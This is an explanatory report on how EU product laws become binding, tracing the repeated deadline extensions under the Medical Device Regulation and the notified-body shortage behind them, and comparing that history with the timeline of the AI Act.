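# Lessons from delayed EU product regulation for the timelines of AI safety obligations

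## How does an EU product law become an obligation that companies must meet?

The European Union regulates most manufactured goods, from toys and lifts to pacemakers, through a common legal model. Legislators decide what a product must achieve, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer must show that the product complies before selling it. In 2017 the EU adopted a strict law of this kind for medical devices, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), after scandals over unsafe implants. It has since moved the deadlines for devices already on sale from 2024 to 2027 and 2028. In July 2026 it also postponed the central obligations of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which follows the same model. The reasons for delay lie mostly in what has to happen after legislators adopt such a law and before companies can comply with it.

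### From requirement to CE mark

Until the 1980s European legislators tried to write the technical detail into the law itself, which was slow, partly because every member state had to agree. In 1979, in a dispute over the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon, the Court of Justice ruled that a member state could not normally keep out goods lawfully on sale in another. According to the European Commission's handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), that judgment led ministers to adopt a "New Approach" in 1985. Legislation would contain only the essential requirements for a product, and standards would set out the technical specifications. Some 27 directives followed this pattern, compared with about 700 of the older kind, but they were broad enough to open up entire industrial sectors.

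An essential requirement describes a result. The MDR, for example, obliges manufacturers of sterile devices to sterilise them by an appropriate, validated method, without naming one. To learn what counts as validated, companies turn to harmonised standards such as EN ISO 11135, which sets out how to develop and validate a process for sterilising devices with ethylene oxide gas. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standardisation organisations to write these standards. Once it has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must treat the product as meeting the matching requirement unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may choose another route, but must then prove that it satisfies the law, which usually means bringing in an outside assessor.

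The procedure for proving it is the conformity assessment. At the light end is internal control, in which the manufacturer does all the checking. At the heavy end, a notified body reviews the company's whole quality system and the design of the product. A notified body is an organisation, public or private, that a member state has examined and authorised for this work, a process known as designation. How heavy the procedure is depends on the risk, and the MDR has four classes. An ordinary sticking plaster belongs to class I, a hearing aid to class IIa, an X-ray machine to class IIb and a breast implant to class III. As Melvin (2022), in *The European Medical Device Regulation*, explains, manufacturers can assess class I devices themselves, while devices in the higher classes have to go to a notified body. (A few class I products, such as sterile ones, need a notified body too.)

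When the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then be sold in every member state. Most products need no prior government approval. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product even after a notified body has certified it. National market surveillance authorities check goods on sale and can order a company to withdraw or recall dangerous ones. This kind of enforcement was neglected for a long time. In 2008 the EU adopted the New Legislative Framework, a template for all its product laws, and the European Commission regards the policy on market surveillance as the framework's most important change.

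### What went wrong under the device directives

Medical devices came under the model in the 1990s, through three directives. A directive sets an outcome that member states must reach but lets each write its own rules for reaching it, so practice varied. Melvin describes early legislation with a trade and engineering focus, in which one set of requirements replaced a patchwork of national tests and the standards dealt mainly with processes, testing and manufacturing. Patients gained from this because new and complex devices could reach them several years earlier in the EU than in the United States, according to studies from the period cited in the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the new device rules. However, some devices were sold with too little evidence and later withdrawn.

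The best-known failure was a fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). A notified body had approved its breast implants for filling with medical-grade silicone, but for several years PIP used industrial silicone instead, and thousands of women around the world suffered harm. Certification relies on the documents a manufacturer submits and what inspectors see when they visit. Unannounced inspections and checks on finished products might have exposed the switch, but under the directives notified bodies differed widely in how they used them.

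Two other cases had more to do with weak evidence. Metal-on-metal hip replacements, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket, can shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue. The manufacturer DePuy sent out a safety notice about its version in August 2010. In July 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration published a safety update on mesh that surgeons implanted through the vagina to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place. Both products had reached patients through the normal procedure. The European Commission attributes the safety problems of the time to missing clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies, patchy reporting by manufacturers after sale and poor coordination between member states.

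Fraud and insufficient evidence need different remedies, and insufficient evidence takes much longer to fix. An authority can order surprise inspections within months to detect fraud, but a clinical study of an implant takes years.

Legislators attempted both. In the MDR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017), they kept the basic model and tightened most of its parts. Manufacturers of high-risk devices must now run a clinical investigation in more cases. Under the directives, a company could frequently avoid one by claiming that its device was equivalent to another already on sale. Melvin notes that the MDR allows this less often and requires a contract between the two manufacturers. Every notified body, including those that had certified devices for decades, needed a new designation under the MDR and must now make unannounced visits to its clients.

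The MDR also introduced traceability. Each device carries a unique identifier that specifies its model and its lot or batch. Hospitals must record this identifier for class III implants, so they can find the patients who received an implant from a faulty batch. Several member states already had their own registers, but these were partly incompatible and could not be used to trace a device across borders. A new EU database, EUDAMED, was to hold records of devices, certificates, incidents and companies in one place.

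Because the MDR is a regulation, its text applies directly and identically in every member state. A companion law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), covers tests on samples such as blood. The European Commission acknowledges that the stricter requirements meant a heavier burden for most participants in the system, and that closer coordination would need more resources.

### The dates, and what has to exist by then

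A product law enters into force shortly after publication, and the Commission and the member states can then begin preparing, but companies do not have to follow it until the application date. The MDR entered into force on 25 May 2017 and applied from 26 May 2021, after a one-year postponement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some provisions applied sooner. Advisera's *Entry into force and date of application*, which reproduces the relevant article, gives 26 November 2017 for the rules on notified bodies. The earlier date was meant to let these organisations apply for designation well before manufacturers needed them.

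Beyond the application date runs the transition period, during which manufacturers may go on selling devices that hold a valid approval under the old directives. Regulators call these legacy devices. The period was originally to end on 26 May 2024, and the Council of the European Union (2023) records that legislators kept that date when they postponed the application date. (The Commission's handbook also uses "transitional period" for the wait between entry into force and application. For medical devices the term means continued sale under an old approval.)

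During a transition period, the CE mark shows only that a product meets whichever set of rules its manufacturer applied. Since 2021, for example, two pacemakers have been able to carry the same mark even though one was certified under requirements from the 1990s.

Whether a product must meet new requirements under these deadlines depends on when a manufacturer or importer first supplies that individual product, a step lawyers call placing it on the market. The European Commission gives the hypothetical example of a taximeter that its manufacturer sells to a distributor on 10 January, before new requirements apply from 1 March. A garage may still install the taximeter on 20 March, unless the new law provides otherwise.

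According to the handbook, this waiting time is meant to let companies, authorities and notified bodies adjust and so "avert the risk of blocking production". But they may not all adjust in time. For example, the manufacturer of a class III implant cannot sell a new implant without a certificate, which only a notified body can issue. The notified body cannot act until it has been designated under the new law. For that, a national authority must examine it, and the authority needs its own staff and procedures to do so. If either of them is late, the manufacturer cannot sell the new implant, however well it has prepared.

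Missing standards are a smaller problem. The European Commission states that a law can apply before its standards are finished. A company can still comply without them, but it has to work out what the requirement means and then persuade an assessor. This takes time and money, and the answer may differ in another country. Manufacturers were in this position under the MDR for a while. The Commission had to have all the old device standards reassessed against the new law, and in mid-2022, a year after the application date, Melvin wrote that this work was still under way. Regulators encouraged manufacturers to keep using the remaining standards as the state of the art, though without the legal presumption of conformity. By October 2025 there were 36 harmonised standards under the MDR.

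Guidance matters for similar reasons. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a group of national authorities, has published more than 100 documents on how to interpret the MDR and IVDR. These documents are not binding in the way the regulations are. But a manufacturer that has built its clinical file around one reading of the law will have to redo it if the notified body prefers another, and late guidance makes this more likely.

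Legislators planned for the possibility that the EUDAMED database would be late. If it was not ready on the MDR's application date, the duties that depended on it would start only six months after the Commission announced that it worked. This proved wise, because the Commission eventually made use of the first four of EUDAMED's six modules mandatory from 28 May 2026, nine years after the MDR entered into force. In the meantime, authorities relied on other ways of registering and exchanging the information. The MDR had no comparable clause for notified bodies, so it would apply on the set date even if too few of them had been designated.

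### The AI Act on the same model

The AI Act applies this system to artificial intelligence, and a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* ties it to the New Legislative Framework. The Act uses the same parts: essential requirements (on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy), harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity, conformity assessment, notified bodies, the CE mark and market surveillance. These apply in full only to "high-risk" systems. The briefing *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, describes the other tiers: a few prohibited practices, some systems with transparency duties, and a remainder that the law does not regulate. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its general application date is 2 August 2026.

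High-risk systems fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems are high-risk because they are intended for a use listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring or credit scoring. Most of their providers can assess compliance themselves through internal control, though some biometric systems are an exception. Product-embedded systems are high-risk because they are, or are a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law in Annex I and needs third-party assessment under that law. The MDR is one of those laws, so software that detects tumours in scans may have to comply with both the MDR and the act.

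The AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) moved the application date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for product-embedded ones. The AI Act is also more lenient towards existing products than the MDR. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without new certification as long as the design doesn't change. Under the MDR, a legacy device has an end date even if its manufacturer never changes it.

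General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter, which the Council and the Parliament added to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025. Unlike in the product model, no notified body examines these models and they carry no CE mark. The Commission supervises their providers directly. Harmonised standards could in principle be used here too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points providers to a code of practice instead. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the code does not give providers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

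## When and how did the medical device deadlines move?

Between 2019 and 2024, EU legislators changed the dates in the two device laws five times. In 2020 they postponed the application date of the MDR, which delayed the new rules for every manufacturer. The other four changes mainly lengthened the transition for products already on sale, so a company with a new product gained nothing from them. The EUDAMED database was also years late, which delayed the duties tied to it. A later application date, a longer transition and late public infrastructure are separate kinds of delay that favour different people.

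### The calendar of 2017

As adopted, the MDR was to apply from 26 May 2020. From that date, notified bodies could no longer issue certificates under the old directives, but certificates they had already issued could remain valid. Under the original transitional article, a certificate issued after 25 May 2017 was valid until its own expiry date, at most five years after issue, and became void on 27 May 2024 at the latest. While the certificate was valid, the manufacturer could keep placing the device on the market, provided that the device still complied with the old directive and its design and intended purpose did not change significantly. The MDR's rules on reporting incidents and monitoring products after sale still applied to the device.

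For many devices, the transition would end well before May 2024. A manufacturer whose certificate expired in 2022 could not renew it, because notified bodies could no longer issue that kind. The manufacturer needed an MDR certificate before the old one expired, or it had to stop selling the device.

The outer limit also caused a problem, because every five-year certificate issued after late May 2019 would expire on the same date in May 2024, however recently the notified body had signed it. Manufacturers had good reason to renew as late as they could, and judging by the expiry dates, many did. The European Commission, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), counted 2,370 old certificates expiring in 2022, 4,311 in 2023 and 17,095 in the first five months of 2024.

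A further deadline, the sell-off date, applied to devices with old certificates that manufacturers had already placed on the market. Distributors could supply this stock until 27 May 2025 but not afterwards.

### One more year before the law applied

The pandemic reached Europe shortly before the MDR was due to apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the application date by a year, to 26 May 2021, in *amending Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices* (2020). This act, Regulation 2020/561, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 April 2020, about a month before the original date. According to its recitals, nobody could reasonably have foreseen in 2017 the need for extra resources and for more gloves, masks and intensive-care equipment. The recitals also mention the MDR's complexity and say that authorities, hospitals and companies would very likely be unable to apply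 the law properly in May 2020.

Legislators attached no conditions to the extra year. A national authority could already allow an uncertified device onto its own market in the interest of public health. To address shortages, legislators also gave the Commission the power, effective immediately, to extend such a permission to the whole EU.

The postponement shortened the transition from four years to three, because the transition still ended in May 2024. Manufacturers lost no preparation time, since they could apply for an MDR certificate before the application date. But notified bodies could issue old-style certificates for another year, and new five-year certificates issued that year would still expire in May 2024. The postponement therefore probably made the later rush worse.

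The AI Omnibus is a delay of this kind too, so new AI systems benefit from it as well as existing ones.

### More time for devices already on sale

The 2017 transition covered only devices with an old certificate. It left out certain class I products, which manufacturers had always assessed themselves but which needed a notified body under the MDR. The law firm Bristows noted in *Good news for manufacturers of up-classified Class I medical devices* that software was a prominent case, because the MDR moved so much of it into higher classes. Without an old certificate, these manufacturers would have needed an MDR certificate on the first day the MDR applied.

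In December 2019 the EU gave these manufacturers until 26 May 2024, provided that they had drawn up a declaration of conformity before 26 May 2020. It did this through a corrigendum, which normally corrects slips in a published law. Most entries in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) do just that. One replaces "Annex VII" with "Annex VI", and another moves the sell-off date by a day, to 26 May 2025. But a four-year transition for a whole group of products is a change of policy. The initiative came from the Council, where the ministries of the member states sit, according to the think tank cep in *Deadline extension for medical devices*. Speakers in the European Parliament called it a "procedural disruption", according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *EU Medical Devices Regulation* (2019), but Parliament adopted it.

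The largest extension came in 2023. In its proposal of 6 January, the European Commission cited an estimate that notified bodies would have issued around 7,000 MDR certificates by May 2024, while more than 21,000 old ones were due to expire from January 2023 onwards. It blamed limited capacity at notified bodies and poor preparation by manufacturers, and said the pandemic and Russia's war against Ukraine had made matters worse. It carried out no dedicated impact assessment because of the urgency. The resulting Regulation 2023/607 was in force by 20 March, ten weeks after the proposal.

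*Amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746 as regards the transitional provisions* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2023) extended the transition to 31 December 2027 for class III devices and most class IIb implants, and to 31 December 2028 for the remaining devices, including the class I products from the corrigendum. Some class IIb implants, such as screws, plates, sutures and dental fillings, also have until 2028; the legislation treats these as well-established technologies, according to the Dutch health inspectorate, IGJ. Riskier devices got less extra time because legislators wanted to balance the shortage of notified bodies against patient safety.

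A manufacturer can use the extra time only if all of these conditions hold:

- The device still complies with the old directive.
- There are no significant changes in its design and intended purpose.
- It presents no unacceptable risk to the health or safety of patients, users or other people, or to public health more broadly.
- By 26 May 2024, the manufacturer had set up a quality management system that meets the MDR.
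- By 26 May 2024, it had formally applied to a notified body to assess the device, or a device meant to replace it, and by 26 September 2024 the two had signed a written agreement.

The last two conditions kept a weaker form of the old deadline. In May 2024 a company no longer needed a new certificate, but it had to be in the queue for one to keep the extension. The ban on significant changes also discourages manufacturers from improving old devices, because they can no longer sell a substantially improved device under its old certificate.

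The notified body that had signed the agreement had to take over monitoring of the old device by 26 September 2024, but it was not responsible for its predecessor's assessment under the directive.

Legislators also had to deal with certificates that had already expired, including some 3,509 between May 2021 and December 2022. The new act revived an expired certificate only if the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body before the expiry date, or if a national authority had exempted the device from the normal procedure or ordered the manufacturer to complete it. These extra conditions applied to certificates that had expired before 20 March 2023, according to the Romanian medicines agency ANM (2023).

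Many makers of custom-made class III implants, such as a plate shaped to rebuild one patient's skull, were small firms that had never dealt with a notified body. Makers of these implants could keep selling them without a certificate until 26 May 2026 if they met the same deadlines for applying and signing.

### The end of the sell-off date

The 2023 act also abolished the sell-off date under both the MDR and the IVDR. A device that the manufacturer lawfully places on the market before its transition period ends can now stay in the supply chain indefinitely. Legislators wanted to stop distributors from throwing away safe devices and adding to the shortages.

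An obvious worry is that old devices will stay on the market. In questions and answers that EUbusiness reprinted in *Commission proposes extension of transitional periods* (2023), the Commission replied that the devices had passed the checks in force when they were first sold, that products with a shelf life must still come off the market when it ends, and that authorities continue to monitor incidents. It also expected manufacturers to prefer selling their newly approved devices. These answers are reasonable for a sterile implant with an expiry date but weaker for durable equipment that can sit in a warehouse for years.

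### Two extensions for laboratory tests

The IVDR brought a bigger change than the MDR because many tests on blood and other samples needed assessment by a notified body for the first time. In January 2022, four months before the IVDR applied, legislators adopted Regulation 2022/112. They extended the transition to 26 May 2025 for the riskiest tests and 26 May 2027 for lower-risk ones, citing the pandemic.

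*Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) moved the dates again, to 31 December 2027 for class D (the highest-risk class, which includes HIV tests), the end of 2028 for class C, and the end of 2029 for class B and sterile class A tests. Its recitals gave the same reasons as in 2023, insufficient capacity at notified bodies and a slow transition, along with the risk of shortages. They no longer cited COVID-19.

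The conditions for test makers resemble those for medical devices, but improve on them by spreading the application dates over three years so that notified bodies do not receive all the files at once. In 2023 device manufacturers of every class had faced the same application date. The deadline for one of the requirements for tests that hospitals make for their own use also moved, from May 2028 to the end of 2030.

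Since 10 January 2025, the 2024 act has also required manufacturers of devices and tests to give at least six months' warning, except in exceptional circumstances, before interrupting or stopping a supply if this could seriously harm patients. In a December 2025 reform proposal, the Commission called the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution".

### A database without a date

The Commission itself was late with EUDAMED, the medical device database. The MDR set 25 March 2020 as the target for announcing that the database worked, and legislators moved this to 25 March 2021 when they postponed the regulation's application date. The Commission missed that date too. It opened a module for registering companies in December 2020 and modules for devices and certificates in October 2021, but their use was voluntary.

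The EUDAMED duties stayed voluntary because legislators had provided that, if the database was late, the duties would begin only once all of it worked. The slowest module, for clinical studies, held back the others. The 2024 act's recitals describe this module as significantly delayed by technically complex requirements and workflows. The European Parliament and Council of the EU therefore dropped the fixed target and allowed each part to start separately, with the same six months' notice.

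The modules for companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance became mandatory on 28 May 2026. Manufacturers had six more months to enter devices already on sale, and notified bodies have until late May 2027 to enter the latest certificates for them. The module for reporting incidents was to follow, and the one for clinical studies was still under development in December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025).

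The late module also delays a coordinated procedure under the MDR that has little to do with record-keeping, in which countries together assess a clinical study that takes place in several of them. The procedure becomes compulsory for all member states five years after the Commission announces that the clinical studies module works, so the end of 2030 at the earliest.

| Change | Old date | New date | Stated reason | Main conditions |
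|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigendum, December 2019: class I devices newly needing a notified body | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2024 | None in the text | Declaration of conformity before 26 May 2020; no significant change |
| Regulation 2020/561: MDR application date | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | COVID-19 | None |
| Regulation 2022/112: IVDR transition | May 2022 (tests new to notified bodies) or May 2024 (tests with an old certificate) | 26 May 2025 to 26 May 2027, by class | COVID-19 | Compliance with the old directive; no significant change |
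| Regulation 2023/607: MDR transition | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 or 2028, by class | Notified body capacity, unprepared manufacturers, risk of shortages | No significant change or unacceptable risk; quality system and application by 26 May 2024; agreement by 26 September 2024 |
| Regulation 2023/607: sell-off of stock | 26 May 2025 for MDR legacy devices | No end date | Avoiding waste and shortages | Device lawfully placed on the market in time |
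| Regulation 2024/1860: IVDR transition | 26 May 2025, 2026 or 2027, by class | 31 December 2027, 2028 or 2029, by class | Notified body capacity, slow transition, risk of shortages | As for the MDR, with a quality system by 26 May 2025; application by 26 May 2025, 2026 or 2027; agreement four months later |
| EUDAMED | Announcement due 25 March 2020, then 25 March 2021 | First four modules mandatory from 28 May 2026 | Technical complexity of the clinical studies module | Each module starts six months after the Commission's notice |

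### One hip implant under both calendars

Suppose a notified body certified a hip implant, a class III device, on 1 October 2018. The certificate expires on 30 September 2023, and the manufacturer has no MDR certificate yet.

Under the original calendar, a manufacturer whose certificate expires on 30 September 2023 can place new implants on the market only until that day, even though the outer limit for certificates is May 2024. Distributors can supply the implants they already hold until 27 May 2025 (26 May after the corrigendum), and then the model must leave the market. The 2020 postponement changes neither the September 2023 date nor the May 2025 date.

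The certificate is still valid when the 2023 act takes effect, so the amended calendar extends it automatically. The manufacturer can place new implants on the market until 31 December 2027, four years and three months longer than before. To do so, it must have its quality system in place and apply by 26 May 2024, then sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024. If it misses either deadline, it must stop placing implants on the market on that date. If it makes a significant change to the design of the implant's stem in 2025, it needs an MDR certificate before it can sell the new version.

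A certificate that expired on 31 January 2023 would have become valid again on 20 March if the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body before the expiry date. Otherwise, a national authority would have had to intervene.

The amended calendar sets no deadline for supplying devices that are already on the market. In 2029, a distributor could still lawfully supply a hip implant approved under a 1993 directive, provided that the manufacturer had placed it on the market by the end of 2027 and its sterile packaging had not expired.

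## Why were there too few notified bodies?

When the MDR began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies could issue certificates under it. Each had needed a new designation, which took almost three years on average. By the time the number of notified bodies had recovered, most of the original transition period was over.

### Why every body had to start again

Under the directives, each member state designated and supervised the notified bodies on its own territory, following imprecise legal requirements. While the European Commission was preparing the MDR, national authorities and manufacturers told it that bodies differed greatly in how thoroughly they examined clinical evidence, and the bodies agreed. These differences affected patients everywhere, because a certificate from any body gave access to every national market. In 2013 the Commission set clearer binding criteria for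 designation, but they did not cover bodies that assessed laboratory tests.

Every existing notified body had to apply again under the MDR, and experts from outside its country would take part in the examination. If legislators had let the existing designations stand and inspected the bodies gradually, the weakest ones would have gone on certifying implants under a law intended to raise their standards. Of the 51 bodies that held an MDR designation in October 2025, 45 had already held one under the directives. The authorities therefore spent most of their effort on organisations that had been certifying devices for years.

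While they waited, those organisations continued to supervise the holders of old certificates, which brought in fees but also took up staff time.

### The route to a designation

Designation under the MDR has six main steps:

1. The organisation applies to the responsible authority in its own country and lists the types of device it wants to certify.
2. The authority reviews the documents and writes a preliminary assessment.
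3. A joint assessment team, with experts from the Commission and from other member states, goes through the documents and then inspects the organisation together with the national authority. They record every point on which it falls short of the MDR.
4. The organisation draws up a plan for correcting these faults, and the national authority checks it.
5. The joint team gives its opinion on the plan.
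6. The national authority writes its final report and decides. The designation takes effect the day after it appears in NANDO, the EU's public register of notified bodies, and only then can manufacturers apply.

The Commission puts the average time for this whole process at 1,041 days under the MDR, with a median of 1,022 days. For laboratory tests under the IVDR, the average was 1,166 days.

After the inspection, a median of 245 days passed before the authority accepted the organisation's corrective plan. After the joint team's opinion, the authority typically took another 197 days to reach its decision. Together, these two periods make up roughly two fifths of the total time.

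The joint team has no role in either period, so the Commission blames inefficiency at national rather than EU level. This conclusion needs some caution, because the Commission helps run the procedure and took the figures from its own internal records. The 245 days also include the time applicants spent working out how to correct their faults, most of which concerned their own procedures and resources. Authorities in some member states recorded far more faults than those in others, which suggests that they were not all applying the same standard. Countries with many notified bodies did not necessarily supply more experts for the joint teams.

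The legislators allowed too little time for designation. Organisations could apply from 26 November 2017, 912 days before the MDR was originally due to apply. An organisation that applied on the first day and took the average time would have been designated in early October 2020, four months after the MDR's original application date, and could only then have started on its first files. According to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all notified bodies for the Commission, most bodies need 13 to 18 months to assess a manufacturer's quality system together with a product. At that pace, the first certificates would have arrived between late 2021 and the spring of 2022.

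The pandemic added to the delay by disrupting on-site audits and diverting staff at national authorities to other work. But applications had already been open for more than two years by March 2020, so the pandemic can explain only part of the delay.

The procedure became faster. The most recent body to complete it by the time of the Commission's 2025 evaluation took 745 days under the MDR, which is still more than two years. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) also noted after the 2023 extension that designation had become more efficient.

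### From 18 bodies to 51

The *Medical Device Survey 2025* by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, gives the number of designated bodies for each year and the certificates that Team-NB's members had issued.

| Year | Bodies designated under the MDR | MDR certificates issued by Team-NB members, cumulative | Issued during the year | Issued during the year per designated member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
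| 2020 | 18 | 180 | – | – |
| 2021 | 25 | 892 | 712 | 34 |
| 2022 | 36 | 2,439 | 1,547 | 62 |
| 2023 | 42 | 4,873 | 2,434 | 76 |

Each designated member issued more than twice as many certificates in 2023 as in 2021. Newly designated bodies therefore took time to reach full output. They had to work through their first files under the MDR, and most of those files took more than a year.

The number of MDR bodies reached 50 in 2024 and 51 in October 2025, when 12 more applications were in progress. By then 13 applicants under the MDR and IVDR had withdrawn, four of them from the United Kingdom, which had left the EU in 2020. Growth was slower under the IVDR, which covers laboratory tests. *MDCG releases guidance on addressing lack of Notified Body capacity* (Bristows, 2022) counted only seven IVDR bodies in September 2022, four months after that law began to apply. By October 2025 there were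 19.

The number of notified bodies is a rough measure of capacity, because a few large ones issue much of the total number of certificates. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the MDR and IVDR, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

### Specialised devices and scarce staff

A notified body may certify only the kinds of device it is approved for. An EU list of codes defines these kinds. Some codes stand for types of product, such as active implants, and others for particular technologies or manufacturing processes. To certify pacemakers, a body needs the code for that type of implant and codes for the technologies involved.

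Notified bodies obtained 92% of the medical device codes they applied for, so refusals explain little of the thin coverage. The Commission found that the least covered codes generally concern highly complex devices, such as active implants, which require specialised expertise. A body without that expertise had little reason to apply for the code. Adding a code later is also difficult because the body must repeat the whole designation procedure. By the time of the evaluation, authorities had completed three of nine such requests under the two laws.

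The manufacturer of a complex implant could therefore have far fewer bodies to choose from than the total number suggests. In the surveys behind the evaluation, by far the most common reason for refusing an application was that the product lay outside the body's designation, which accounted for 631 of 1,149 refusals. Some of these manufacturers may simply have applied to the wrong body. Others may have tried one after another because they could not find a suitable one with free capacity.

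Expertise was scarce partly because the MDR sets high requirements for assessors. Someone who reviews a product's technical documentation needs a relevant degree and four years of professional experience with healthcare products or in related work, including two years with the kind of device or technology under review. People with this background are likely to already work for a manufacturer or another notified body. New recruits also needed training in the MDR's requirements. The Commission reports that notified bodies had to expand quickly, especially in clinical and software assessment, and that this led to recruitment problems and higher overheads.

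The timing of designation made hiring riskier. An applicant had to show that it had enough qualified staff before it could be designated, but it could earn nothing from MDR certificates until afterwards. It had to pay the extra staff from other income without knowing whether the procedure would take two years or four.

By June 2025, notified bodies had the equivalent of 4,888 full-time staff assessing devices and tests, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. About a quarter of them were outside contractors, and 992 had relevant clinical expertise. Another 1,402 worked in administration and support.

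### The queue in early 2023

In March 2023 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) put the number of old certificates still valid at 21,376. Team-NB's members had issued 2,439 − 892 = 1,547 MDR certificates during 2022. If they had carried on at that pace, replacing every old certificate would have taken

21,376 ÷ 1,547 ≈ 14 years.

This assumes that none of the old certificates had a replacement yet. If each of the 2,439 MDR certificates issued so far had replaced an old one, 18,937 would remain, and the estimate would fall to about 12 years.

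Team-NB's members accounted for about four fifths of all certificates in 2025. If their share was the same in 2022, all notified bodies together issued about 1,930 certificates a year, and replacing the full stock would have taken 11 years. The Austrian institute's figures, which cover every body, give a similar estimate. The number of MDR certificates rose from 1,069 in April 2022 to 2,951 in March 2023, a pace of about 2,050 a year, at which replacing the stock would have taken a little over 10 years.

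The old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, 14 months later. To replace them all in time, notified bodies would have had to issue about as many certificates every month as Team-NB's members had issued in all of 2022.

The calculation uses the pace at one point in time, and the pace was rising. Old and new certificates also do not match one to one. A manufacturer might cover several old certificates with one new one, or give up a product altogether, which would shorten the queue. But some MDR certificates went to new products, or to devices that had never needed a certificate before, so they did not reduce the old stock. The gap was too large for these corrections to close. Even if manufacturers had abandoned half of the old certificates and Team-NB's members had doubled their output, replacing the rest would have taken about three and a half years.

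The problem was visible well before 2023. In July 2022 Melvin, citing Team-NB's figures for the previous year, warned that notified bodies might not be able to issue enough certificates before the transition ended. The Commission's 2023 proposal cited an estimate of around 7,000 MDR certificates by May 2024, which turned out to be too low. The Austrian institute counted 6,978 in February of that year and 8,900 in June.

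### Was capacity the main cause?

In 2022 most of those involved thought the shortage of notified bodies was a serious constraint. EU health ministers raised it at a meeting in June. By September, according to Bristows, everyone, including the Commission, had acknowledged that there were too few bodies to avoid bottlenecks even for existing devices.

The refusals from that time support the same conclusion. By October 2022, notified bodies had refused 232 of the 8,120 MDR applications they had received. The reason was insufficient resources in 61 cases and a product outside the body's designation in 66. Refusals were a small share of applications, but the figures leave out everything that happened before a formal application, such as a body turning a manufacturer away by telephone.

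National authorities were already considering causes other than capacity. The MDCG's position paper *Transition to the MDR and IVDR* (2022), which proposed 19 measures, covered both notified bodies and the supply of devices. RAPS (2022), an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the group saw "multiple causes which require a mix of solutions", including how ready manufacturers were.

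The number of applications supports this view. By March 2023, notified bodies had received roughly 11,000 MDR applications and issued 2,951 certificates, so thousands of applications were in progress or waiting. But there were about twice as many old certificates as applications. One application can lead to several certificates, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Some manufacturers may have held back because they could not find a body to take them. Even so, faster assessment alone could not have produced certificates for devices whose manufacturers had not yet applied.

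Manufacturers also account for much of the time an assessment takes. In the Austrian institute's June 2025 survey, notified bodies estimated that a file spends 44% of the time with them and 56% with the manufacturer. Manufacturers have to revise their documents, many of which are incomplete when first submitted. The bodies have an interest in attributing the time to manufacturers, and individual estimates of their own share ranged from 20% to 90%. But the Commission also surveyed companies and concluded from both surveys that the time divides almost evenly.

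This split covers only the period after a manufacturer and a notified body have signed a contract. It leaves out the time the manufacturer spent looking for a notified body, and the years when a suitable one was still waiting to be designated. It is therefore weak evidence about 2021 and 2022, when the shortage was worst.

By 2025 the shortage had largely ended for medical devices. The Commission judged that MDR bodies had reached a capacity comparable to that under the directives, and companies and other interested parties no longer saw capacity as a main problem. In June 2025, 47 of 50 MDR bodies were accepting new clients, and in 62% of cases a manufacturer had a signed agreement within two months of applying. Team-NB reported that its members' assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025, the first drop in employees in more than ten years, and that their use of contractors fell by 21%. This suggests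 that the bodies no longer had more work than they could handle, unless they were unable to replace people who left.

Comparable capacity may not be enough, because assessments under the MDR are more demanding. The Commission admits that it has too little data about demand to tell whether resources are sufficient. It reached no conclusion about laboratory tests, because far more of them now need a notified body.

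The shortage was enough on its own to make the May 2024 deadline impossible to meet for most existing devices. Even with 50 bodies in place from the start, the deadline might still have been missed. Those bodies could have processed the applications they had much sooner, but manufacturers were responsible for about half of the time each certificate took, and for deciding whether to apply at all.

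## Were manufacturers unprepared, and how did they press for more time?

In October 2022, with 19 months of the original transition left, 22,793 old certificates were still valid. Notified bodies had received only 8,120 applications under the MDR, according to the Commission's *Survey on certifications and applications* (2023). One application can cover several certificates, but many manufacturers had clearly not applied yet. National authorities blamed poor preparation, while manufacturers blamed late guidance and the shortage of notified bodies. Some manufacturers also had a financial reason to wait, because the deadline might move.

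### What notified bodies received

In a survey for the European Commission's 2025 evaluation, 71.2% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate, and 52.5% said that more than three quarters were. In these reports, manufacturers of medical devices and laboratory tests set out the evidence that a product is safe and works.

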